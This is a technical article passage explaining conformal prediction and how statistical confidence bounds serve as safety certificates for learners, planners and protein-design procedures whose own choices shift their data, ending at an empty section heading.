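# Statistical confidence bounds as safety certificates for agents that change their own data

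## What a confidence bound certifies and what it assumes

A safety certificate is a statement that a system's error or harm stays below a limit, with a stated probability and under listed assumptions. A hospital might want one for a model that predicts how patients respond to a drug, and a carmaker might want one for the software that keeps a car away from pedestrians. Engineers can rarely derive such a statement from the inner workings of a neural network, but they can record how the system performs on a sample of cases and use the results to calculate a confidence bound, which is a limit on how badly it can perform on further cases.

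The inference depends on new cases resembling the recorded ones. This is often reasonable for a model that only forecasts the weather, since the forecast does not affect the weather. It is less reasonable for an agent that chooses its own experiments, revises its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes) or provokes reactions from the people around it, because such an agent changes the cases it will meet. Researchers have built several kinds of bound for such agents, and each replaces resemblance with another assumption. Many of these bounds start from conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999.

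### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a prediction set, which is a range or list of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. That probability is the coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for fitting the model apart from the data for measuring its errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes to four steps:

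1. Fit a model on one part of the data and then leave it alone.
2. Take n further examples with known outcomes, the calibration data, and compute for each a nonconformity score: a number that grows as the prediction fits the outcome less well. For a numerical prediction the absolute error will do.
3. Choose a risk tolerance α, the failure rate that the user accepts. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this threshold q.
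4. For a new input, output every outcome whose score would be at most q.

If the score is absolute error, step 4 gives an interval from q below the prediction to q above it. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave to the true class. The set then contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 1−q.

If k is larger than n, no such score exists. The threshold is then infinite and the set contains every possible outcome, which is valid but useless. A finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is nine calibration examples for α = 0.1 and 999 for α = 0.001.

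The coverage guarantee does not require a good model. A poor model has large errors, so its threshold is large and its sets are wide. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give sets with the right coverage, though the sets are then random samples of the possible outcomes. The model and the choice of score determine only how informative the sets are.

### The rank argument

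The coverage comes from exchangeability, the property that reordering the data does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence is not required. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

To prove the guarantee, let S be the score of a new case's true outcome, which nobody knows yet. By step 4 of the recipe, the prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when S ≤ q. Since q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, and setting ties aside, S ≤ q exactly when S ranks among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. This is true of any n+1 distinct numbers. Only the next step uses exchangeability. If every ordering of the n+1 cases is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks. The probability that it holds one of the lowest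 k is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α by the choice of k. Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) give this proof in *Conformal Prediction* and also show that, for scores without ties, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, put the same step in a form that is easier to generalise. If the values of all n+1 cases are known but their order is not, exchangeability means that each value is equally likely to belong to the new case. An agent that influences which case comes next makes some values more likely than others, so k/(n+1) is the wrong probability.

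### One calibration set

Suppose a hospital uses 99 patients and α = 0.1 to calibrate a model that predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Then k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 mmHg, a patient with a predicted drop of 12 mmHg gets an interval from 6 to 18 mmHg, and the actual drop lies inside it with probability 90/100.

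This 0.90 is the marginal coverage, an average over the random choice of both the 99 calibration patients and the next patient. But the hospital calibrates once and then applies the same 6 mmHg margin to thousands of people. The long-run hit rate of that particular margin, called the calibration-conditional coverage, is more useful to the hospital, and it varies from one calibration set to another.

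The distribution of the coverage is known exactly when the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties. For each of the n calibration scores, some fraction of future scores falls below it, and these n fractions behave like independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest fraction, so it follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. For the hospital this is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 0.90, and about 6% give one below 0.85. The hospital cannot tell from its calibration scores alone whether its own coverage is high or low.

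*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) accounts for this variation with a two-parameter guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the miss rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 99 patients, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.22. Vovk's sharper version, which uses the binomial distribution directly, lowers it to about 0.15. A hospital that insists on 0.10 can raise the threshold from the 90th smallest error to the 95th. This cuts the chance that coverage falls below 0.90 from 46% to 2.5%, but widens the intervals for everyone. More data also helps. With 1,000 calibration points and the same α, about 96% of the Beta distribution lies between 0.88 and 0.92, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

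"The miss rate is at most 10% on average over calibration sets" and "with 95% confidence, the miss rate of this system is at most 15%" can both describe the same 99 patients and threshold, but only the second is about the particular system the hospital will run.

A check on fresh data adds its own noise. The formula in Angelopoulos and Bates gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the hit rate the hospital would observe on 100 further patients, so an observed 0.84 is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

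### Coverage for each individual case

Both guarantees still average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case in which 90% of people belong to group A, 10% belong to group B, and the sets always contain the true outcome for A and never for B. Coverage is 90%, as promised, but the sets are worthless for anyone in group B. A patient would like conditional coverage, meaning a probability of at least 1−α that the set contains the true outcome for people with exactly that patient's age, history and symptoms.

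No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. Vovk proved this for any input value that has zero probability, which includes nearly every input when the inputs contain a continuous measurement. For numerical outcomes, a method with conditional coverage under every distribution must output sets of infinite length with probability at least 1−α. For classification, it must include each possible label with probability at least 1−α, so with 1,000 classes and α = 0.1 the average set contains at least 900 labels.

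The reason is that a finite sample almost certainly contains no example from a sufficiently rare region of inputs. If outcomes inside that region spread over an enormous range, the data would still look the same, and the method would produce nearly the same sets. The guarantee has to hold in that case too, so the sets must already be wide enough there to cover the enormous range. Because this argument works for any rare region and any range, the sets must be enormous nearly everywhere. A statistician can block the argument by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with inputs or follow a particular model, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption as well.

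Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether the problem could be avoided by requiring only coverage of 1−α within every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Running the ordinary method at the stricter tolerance αδ trivially meets this requirement. If α is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, that means using intervals with 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. They proved that no method can meet the requirement with substantially shorter intervals in expectation.

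Vovk showed that calibrating each group on its own members gives coverage within a few groups that the user names in advance. This leaves less data for setting each threshold. If the hospital splits its 99 patients into ten groups of about ten, the threshold for each group at α = 0.1 is the largest error in that group.

### From a prediction set to a safe plan

Coverage is a property of a predictor, so a safety certificate for an agent also needs a rule connecting predictions to the agent's actions. This is usually a worst-case rule, under which the agent may adopt a plan only if it is safe for every outcome in the prediction set.

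*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) works through the construction for a car and a pedestrian. A predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path. The score of a recorded path is the largest distance between the pedestrian's forecast and actual positions at any moment of the trip. The threshold q defines a tube of radius q around the forecast, and the planner looks for the route that minimizes its objective while staying safe for every path inside the tube. If the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian and q is 1.2 metres, it must stay at least 1.7 metres from the forecast position at every step.

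The planner allows for every pedestrian path in the tube, so the plan is safe whenever the pedestrian's actual path lies there. This happens with probability at least 1−α, so the plan is safe with at least that probability. As long as the pedestrian ignores the car, the choice of plan does not affect the probability that the path lies in the tube. The planner can therefore search any number of routes and pick the most aggressive one that satisfies the constraint without weakening the guarantee.

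Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues developed an earlier form of this scheme in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) and tested it in simulation. Their planner makes a new forecast at every time step, so it needs many thresholds to hold at once. They divided the total failure probability δ equally among T steps and relied on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. This method is simple but makes the prediction regions larger than necessary. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. With δ = 0.05 and T = 30, each step was allowed a failure probability of 1 in 600, so the threshold was the second-largest error among the 1,500 calibration trajectories. The car broke the distance constraint in 1 of 100 test runs, where the theorem allows up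 to 5%. In a simpler scene with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside all their regions, where the theorem requires at least 95%.

The CARLA experiment is a looser test of the theorem than it appears from the numbers. The drive lasted 60 planning steps, but the calibration data were too few for that horizon, so the team computed thresholds for 30. They also used the smallest of several thresholds for each look-ahead time, and they softened the constraint because their model of the car did not match the simulator's. The test trajectories came from the same batch of recordings as the calibration data, so the assumption that the two resemble each other held by design. The theorem also assumes that some plan satisfies the constraint at every step, but a robot surrounded by large regions may have no permissible move.

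Is it excessive to plan against the worst outcome in the set? Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that for one kind of decision-maker it is optimal. Their agent observes an input X, takes an action a(X) and receives a utility u(a(X), Y) that depends on an unknown outcome Y. They call a function ν a utility certificate if

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1−α,

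so that the agent receives at least the certified utility in all but a fraction α of cases. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the outcome beyond a prediction set with coverage 1−α, and α is below one half. Then choosing the action with the best worst case over the set gives the highest certified utility, on average over inputs, that the agent can secure against the least favourable distribution. More surprisingly, even an agent that knew the full distribution would lose nothing by first compressing it into a prediction set, provided that the set suits the agent's utility function. The smallest possible sets are in general not the best ones for this purpose.

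The result applies to agents that care about a quantile of their utility, known in finance as value at risk. An agent that maximises average utility does better with well-calibrated probabilities. A quantile ignores how bad the remaining cases are, so a plan that scratches a bumper in 5% of cases and one that kills someone in 5% of cases can receive the same certificate at α = 0.05. A user who cares about the difference has to choose a much smaller α or bound the expected loss instead of the miss rate, as conformal risk control does.

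### Why distribution-free does not mean robust to change

Conformal prediction is called distribution-free because its guarantee holds for any data distribution, even one that is skewed, lumpy, heavy-tailed or unknown. But the calibration data and the new case must share that distribution. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, warn against confusing the distribution-free property with robustness to distribution shift and call exchangeability a "very strong assumption".

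Coverage can fall sharply if the data change after calibration. In the earlier population, with full coverage in group A and none in group B, coverage falls from 90% to 50% if group B's share of new cases rises from 10% to 50%, even though neither group has changed. Coverage can also fall if the inputs stay the same but the outcomes become harder to predict. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the 90% threshold is about 1.64. If the standard deviation doubles after calibration, the same threshold covers only 59% of cases. The drop can't be detected from the calibration scores in either example, because they all predate the change.

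For a planner, exchangeability depends on its own behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's controls do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. They consider this approximately true when the car drives conservatively, but acknowledge that a robot that comes too close to someone may violate it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what people do when the car accelerates.

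## How a learner's choices invalidate its own bound

A self-induced shift is a change in the data distribution caused by the learner's own choices, such as when a car changes how pedestrians walk. A learner can invalidate its bound in four ways: choosing its next query, visiting new states, provoking reactions, and selecting a policy because the policy's bound looks good. In each case, the repair depends on something that stays fixed.

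### Four routes

A learner that chooses its own queries decides which cases it will have to predict. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who measures the brightness of some proteins, fits a model to the measurements and uses it to propose a brighter protein. The proposed sequence comes from a different distribution than the measured ones, and this new distribution depends on the measurements. But a sequence's brightness doesn't depend on how it was chosen, so the relationship between input and outcome stays fixed. Fannjiang and colleagues call this combination feedback covariate shift. It also occurs in active learning, where a learner requests labels for the inputs it expects to be most informative. Prinster and colleagues simulated both tasks, and ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target coverage in each.

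A new policy can also bring an agent into unfamiliar states even when nobody else is present. Recordings of a careful driver contain few views from the edge of the road, but a learned policy that steers slightly worse will often take the car there. This changes how often each view occurs, while the car's response to the steering wheel and the correct action for each view stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which deals with controllers that keep a physical system inside a safe region, states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. Its method assumes that the system's starting states follow a fixed distribution.

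Other agents may react to the new policy. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) consider a robot whose engineers first record its encounters with others while it leaves no margin for prediction errors. They then calculate a margin from the recordings and add it to the controller. The margin changes how the robot moves, the others respond, and the recorded errors no longer describe the encounters it will have. A pedestrian in the same position may now take a different next step, so the relation between input and outcome changes for any forecaster that ignores the robot. The way people react stays fixed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that one unknown rule determines a pedestrian's next position from the current one, the car's position and action, and the pedestrian's intentions. They also assume that a small change in the car's behaviour has a limited effect on the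 pedestrian.

Selection can invalidate a bound without any change in the world. Suppose a hospital lists many dosing rules in advance, uses one set of patient records to calculate an upper bound on the harm from each, and then adopts the rule with the lowest bound. The choice doesn't change how harmful any rule is, and each bound holds with its stated probability when considered alone. But some of the bounds are too low by chance, and choosing the lowest favours those.

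The route planner in the previous section avoided this problem because all its routes relied on a single tube. Each dosing rule has its own bound, and one can be wrong while the others hold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses this problem for an agent that must choose how far to depart from a safe policy, and aims for a guarantee that applies to the policy the agent chooses.

### A two-region example

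Suppose that 95% of the calibration data come from region A, where the prediction sets miss the true outcome 2% of the time. The other 5% come from region B, where they miss 62% of the time. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.05,

so the coverage is 95%. Now a new policy spends half its time in B. The miss rate rises to

0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.32,

and coverage falls to 68%. The predictor is the same, and so is its miss rate within each region. The old figure of 5% was correct, but it was an average that gave B very little weight.

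If b is the share of time spent in B, the miss rate is 0.02 + 0.60b. An engineer who knew b and the two regional rates could calculate the new miss rate before deploying the policy. In practice the regional rates may be uncertain too. A calibration set of 100 cases would contain about five from B, and three misses among five cases is weak evidence for a rate of 62%.

### Why optimisers favour regions where the model is wrong

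The move into B can result from how the learner chooses, not just from bad luck. A model usually has larger errors where it has less data, and an optimiser that maximises predicted reward can't distinguish a good option from one that the model overrates.

Suppose an engineer uses a model to compare 100 equally good designs, 95 in region A and five in region B. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 0.1 in A and 1 in B. A design in B then gets the highest prediction about 92% of the time. On average, the model overrates the top-ranked design by about 1.2, twelve times the standard deviation in A. Fannjiang and colleagues use "pathological" for regions where predictions are desirable but untrustworthy.

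Their experiments with fluorescent proteins show both the benefit and the danger of strong optimisation. The experiments used a complete set of brightness measurements for 8,192 variants of two parent proteins, so every design could be checked. A setting λ controlled how strongly the procedure favoured sequences with high predictions. For blue fluorescence, random sequences mostly scored below 0.5, but with λ at 4 or more a considerable share of the designs reached about 1.5. Preventing the shift would have meant losing these better proteins. For red fluorescence, the average prediction also kept rising with λ, so an engineer who looked only at predictions would have seen no reason to stop increasing it. But once λ exceeded 2, fewer designs had a confidence interval entirely above the brightness of one of the parents, even though the intervals allowed for the shift.

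Some learners are designed to query inputs where their predictions are uncertain. In the active learning experiments of Prinster and colleagues, the probability of querying an input rose with the model's uncertainty about it. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it concentrates queries where an old error bound is least likely to hold.

### How far coverage can fall

A general limit on the damage uses the total variation distance. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024), a paper about people who alter their inputs in response to a model, gives the standard definition: the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event,

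TV(P, Q) = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|,

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all events E. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same cases.

The bound on coverage follows almost at once. Take a fixed predictor and a fixed threshold q. "The new score is at most q" is an event, so its probability under the new distribution Q can be lower than under the old distribution P by at most TV(P, Q). This holds for every threshold that the calibration data could have produced, so it also holds on average over calibration sets. Therefore

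coverage under Q ≥ coverage under P − TV(P, Q).

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof along these lines.

In the two-region example, the distance is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, the increase in the share of B. The bound guarantees a coverage of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, while the actual coverage is 0.68. The bound is lower because it covers the worst possibility, that every case moved from A to B turns from a hit into a miss. Here the miss rate of those cases rises from 2% to 62%, so coverage falls by 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27.

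| Share of time in B | Distance from old data | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.38 |

No bound based on the distance alone can be tighter, because coverage sometimes falls by the full distance. In the previous section's example of groups A and B, the distance and the fall in coverage were both 0.40.

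The guarantee disappears once the distance reaches the original coverage, as in the last row of the table. A policy that visits only states absent from the old data has a distance of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for it, even if the predictor works well in those states. In practice the bound becomes too weak at much smaller distances. A user who needs 90% coverage from a predictor calibrated at 95% can accept a distance of at most 0.05. The bound also doesn't correct for selection, which may already have inflated the original coverage.

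Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general result that allows any dependence among the cases. They compare the whole data sequence with the sequence obtained by swapping the new case with one of the old ones, and average the distance over the possible swaps. This generality can loosen the bound. For independent data, their result limits the distance for each swap to 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two cases' distributions. With d = 0.45 this is about 0.70, so the guaranteed coverage in the two-region example is only 0.25.

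They also show that comparing the scores, instead of the full data, is enough. This can help greatly when the inputs have many dimensions, because two sets of images may differ in ways that don't affect the prediction errors. Conformal prediction depends only on whether a score falls below a threshold, so the bound can use an even smaller measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of scoring below any one threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the loss of coverage allowed by a total variation bound tends to 2, although coverage can never fall by more than 1. In the same example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports an interval with 90% coverage.

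These refinements need information that a designer often lacks before deployment. To calculate scores under the new policy, the designer needs outcomes under that policy. Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the probability densities. For classification, they instead use unlabelled inputs to bound the coverage gap averaged over all risk tolerances. This works because a classifier's score for every possible label can be calculated without knowing the true label. But the designer still has to collect inputs from the new distribution, and for a new policy this may mean running it before it has a certificate.

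### Compounding error in imitation learning

In a long task, a small error can change the states a learner meets from then on. The standard example is behaviour cloning, in which a learner trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each state. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

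Suppose the task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states the expert would also have reached, so the chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most the error rate at that step on the expert's states. These rates add up to Tε over the task. After the mistake, the learner may reach states the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, for a loss of at most T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

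For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, independent mistakes would average 0.1 per run. If the learner never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that average to about 18.8, almost four times as high. A test on the expert's states would correctly measure one mistake per thousand steps in both cases.

The same process weakens the total variation bound. If two policies disagree with probability 1% at each step, the distance between their state distributions can reach 0.63 after 100 steps. After about 300 steps it can reach 0.95, which reduces a 95% guarantee to 0%.

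Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy visits, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. If the learner's error rate is ε on the states it visits, it does worse than the expert by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide road the expert can correct a swerve in a few steps, so u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic in T again. The method also requires an expert who will label the learner's states and a setting in which an imperfect policy can safely run. The team tested DAgger in two video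 games.

Later papers reach different conclusions about how common quadratic growth is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm avoids it in the worst case without further assumptions. But *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that behaviour cloning often works in practice, and finds that popular benchmarks are easy cases in which the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. In these cases, the learner's error goes to zero with enough data, so it does not compound.

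In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) identified conditions under which the problem is milder. They trained the learner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the bound on the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert, for a given number of demonstrations, grows linearly with task length, or not at all if the total reward for the task has a fixed limit. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the learner's normalised shortfall.

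This result concerns how much a learner can achieve with a given set of demonstrations. It doesn't improve the worst case for a given error rate per step, which still grows quadratically in an example with three states. Anyone who has certified only the error rate on the expert's states should therefore still allow for T²ε. The quadratic bound also depends on counting exact disagreements, which makes little sense for continuous actions such as steering angles, because a learner is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with task length in this setting, even in a physically stable system. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of states avoid this.

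### Self-induced and outside shift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. Barber and colleagues found that, on records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. A forecaster using such data doesn't know how demand will change. Barber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent data, but the user must fix the weights in advance, and they help only if recent cases resemble the next one.

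An agent that causes the shift itself often knows much more about it. *Conformal Policy Control* relies on the agent knowing exactly how probable each action is under the old policy and under any candidate, even though it does not know how the world will respond. The ratio of these two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, determines how much weight each recorded case should get. In protein design, the engineer often also knows the distribution of the original sequences, because a laboratory made them by random mutation from a known recipe. If the design procedure is too complicated for a formula, Fannjiang and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by simulating the procedure repeatedly.

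A likelihood ratio can only reweight cases that the old policy had some chance of producing. If the old policy always drove slowly, we can't learn how pedestrians respond to a fast car by reweighting its records. Over a long task, the ratios for the separate steps multiply, so a few recorded runs may end up with nearly all the weight.

The agent can also limit the shift by staying closer to its old behaviour. Prinster and colleagues tried this in active learning by capping the query probabilities, so that the learner explored slowly until it had gathered more data. The intervals stayed finite and kept their coverage. The researchers call the underlying conflict a "control-consistency dilemma", in which an agent acts to change things that must stay the same for statistical inference.

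Both kinds of shift can occur together. A delivery robot's operators may know exactly how its new policy differs from the old one, but the robot may still meet different pedestrians when the school holidays begin. *Conformal Policy Control* corrects for the change in policy, but if the situations also change, users of the method may have to recalibrate or accept a weaker guarantee.

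## Reweighting calibration data by how the learner chose its inputs

The rank argument requires a new case to be equally likely to hold each of the n+1 observed values, which is no longer true when a learner prefers some inputs. But if we know how strongly the learner prefers them, we can calculate the actual chances and use them in place of 1/(n+1), and the rest of the argument still works. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers extended this idea from a shift fixed in advance to a learner that makes one choice based on its data, and then to a learner that makes many.

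### A shift that is fixed in advance

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, started with the simplest case. The new input comes from a different distribution than the calibration inputs and does not depend on the calibration data, while outcomes depend on inputs in the same way as before. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the input x is under the new distribution than under the old one. Each calibration case gets a share in proportion to its ratio,

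p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)),

and the new case, whose input is x, gets the remaining share. Nobody knows the new case's score yet, so the method treats it as infinite. To find the threshold, sort the calibration scores and add up their shares from the smallest score upward until the total reaches 1−α. If all the ratios are equal, every share is 1/(n+1) and this is ordinary conformal prediction. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant changes nothing, so it is enough to know the ratios relative to one another.

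In the two-region example from the previous section, 95 of 100 calibration cases come from region A and five from region B, and a new policy will divide its time equally between them. The correction gives each case from A a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 and each case from B a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, so each region contributes half of the total weight of 100. If the old prediction sets missed two of the cases in A and three in B, the unweighted miss rate is 5%, but the weighted miss rate is 31%, close to the 32% that the new policy would have.

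The method therefore raises the threshold. With α = 0.1, the threshold can't be lower than the largest of the five errors in B, because leaving out even one case from B would exclude about a tenth of the total weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by sections of aircraft wing. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data and calibrated it on another quarter. They then drew test cases from the remaining half with unequal probabilities they chose, so they knew the true ratios. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

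They also estimated the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the calibration inputs. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being new, the odds p/(1−p) are proportional to the likelihood ratio. Coverage was 91.0% with either logistic regression or a random forest. This approach requires a sample of new inputs but not their outcomes.

### Effective sample size and infinite intervals

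Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective number of calibration cases equals n if all the weights are the same and falls to 1 if a single case has all the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied more from trial to trial for their weighted intervals than for ordinary intervals on unshifted data. When they gave the ordinary method only the effective number of calibration cases, still without a shift, the variation was almost the same as for the weighted intervals.

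The table shows what happens in the two-region example as the policy moves towards B. The number of calibration cases and their total weight both stay at 100.

| Time the new policy spends in B | Weight of a case from B | Effective sample size | Share held by a new case from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2 | 95 | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5 | 54 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10 | 19 | 9.1% |
| 75% | 15 | 9 | 13.0% |
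| 100% | 20 | 5 | 16.7% |

For a policy that spends half its time in B, the 100 cases have an effective sample size of about 19. Under the Beta formula for independent cases, the standard deviation of the coverage at α = 0.1 would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.065.

The last column shows a more serious problem. If the policy spends 75% of its time in B, a new case from B has a weight of 15, and its share of the total weight is 15/(100+15), or 13%. The calibration cases together hold the other 87%, which is less than the 90% that α = 0.1 requires, so the threshold and the prediction interval are both infinite. This would happen for three quarters of the cases that the policy meets.

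The interval is infinite whenever the new case's share of the total weight is greater than α. For α = 0.1, this happens when the new case weighs more than a ninth as much as all the calibration cases combined. With 100 calibration cases, the interval stays finite until the new case weighs about 11 times as much as the average calibration case, but with 16 the limit is about 1.8 times.

Infinite intervals also inflate a method's measured coverage, because each one is certain to contain the true outcome. If a fifth of the intervals are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, the finite intervals contain the true outcome only 87.5% of the time. Anyone judging such a method therefore needs to know how often its intervals are infinite.

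The effective sample size falls much faster if the cases are whole runs of an agent, because the ratios for the steps multiply. Suppose an old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and a new one chooses the first with probability 0.6. The average squared ratio is 1.04 per step, which grows to about 7 over 50 steps and about 50 over 100 steps. A thousand recorded runs would have an effective sample size of about 140 if each had 50 steps, or about 20 if each had 100.

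### When the learner chooses from its own data

The weights above assume that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. This is false for the protein engineer in the previous section, because different measurements would have changed which proteins the model ranked highest. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues worked out the correct weights for this setting, which is called feedback covariate shift.

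For example, a laboratory can measure two proteins, P and Q, and picks the first at random. It measures P and finds a brightness of 3. A program then picks the next protein. After a brightness of 3, it keeps the same protein with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. After a brightness of 1, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. This time it switches to Q, whose brightness is still unknown.

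To decide whether the prediction set for Q should include a brightness of 1, suppose Q has that brightness. The laboratory will then have two results, 3 for P and 1 for Q, which could have arrived in either order. Getting P first and then Q requires a switch after a 3, which has probability 0.2, while getting Q first and then P requires a switch after a 1, which has probability 0.6. Q's share is the chance that Q came last given the two results, which is 0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 25%.

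For a candidate brightness of 3, both orders require a switch after a 3, so Q's share is 50%. The shares depend on the outcome we are trying to predict, so we have to recalculate them for each candidate. A ratio based only on the measurement of P would give Q a share of 20% for every candidate.

The same principle applies with n measurements. To weight an old case, the method swaps it with the new one. It trains the model on all the other old cases plus the new case with its candidate outcome, then calculates the probability that the learner would have chosen the old case's input. Dividing this by the probability of that input under the original sampling gives the likelihood ratio. Fannjiang and colleagues proved that these weights give coverage of at least 1−α for any prediction model, provided the learner can choose only inputs that the original sampling could have produced.

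The method can require a lot of computation because it uses full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for each swap and each candidate outcome instead of setting aside calibration data. With 96 measurements and 111 candidate values for the brightness, a direct calculation would need more than 10,000 models. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, and for Gaussian process regression, the predictions are linear in the candidate value, so only 97 models are needed.

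With plenty of data, a simpler option is to train the model on one part and calibrate on another. Once the model is fixed, the calibration data do not influence the choice of the next input, so the weights for a fixed shift are correct. However, the model has less data to learn from.

### The 2022 protein experiments

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on the fluorescent proteins described in the previous section, with 96, 192 or 384 training sequences and 2,000 trials per setting. For blue fluorescence, coverage was close to the 90% target and never above 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But with little data and strong optimisation, many intervals contained the full range of brightness in the dataset.

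The experiment also included the weights for a fixed shift, which have no guarantee here. These usually gave wider intervals and more coverage than required, so ignoring the feedback in this experiment made the intervals less informative but not unsafe. The two kinds of weights became more alike with more training data, because swapping one case then changes the model less. The comparison covers only one round of design, and in later work, ignoring earlier rounds did more harm.

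A larger experiment used the simpler option of separate calibration data. Its aim was to find variants of a virus's protein shell that package genetic cargo well, so that the virus can carry genes into cells. The team had measurements for about 8.5 million sequences. They held out a million, trained a neural network on the rest and used 10,000 of the held-out sequences for calibration in each of 500 trials. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every strength of optimisation λ. The fraction of infinite sets was near zero for λ up to 4 but over 17% at λ = 7.

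Even with a large calibration set, intervals can become infinite if the learner moves far enough from the calibration data. With 10,000 cases and α = 0.1, a new sequence's ordinary weighted interval becomes infinite when its weight exceeds about 1,100 times the average. Fannjiang and colleagues concluded that a λ of 4 or 5 acceptably balanced better sequences against reliable predictions.

### Many rounds of choices

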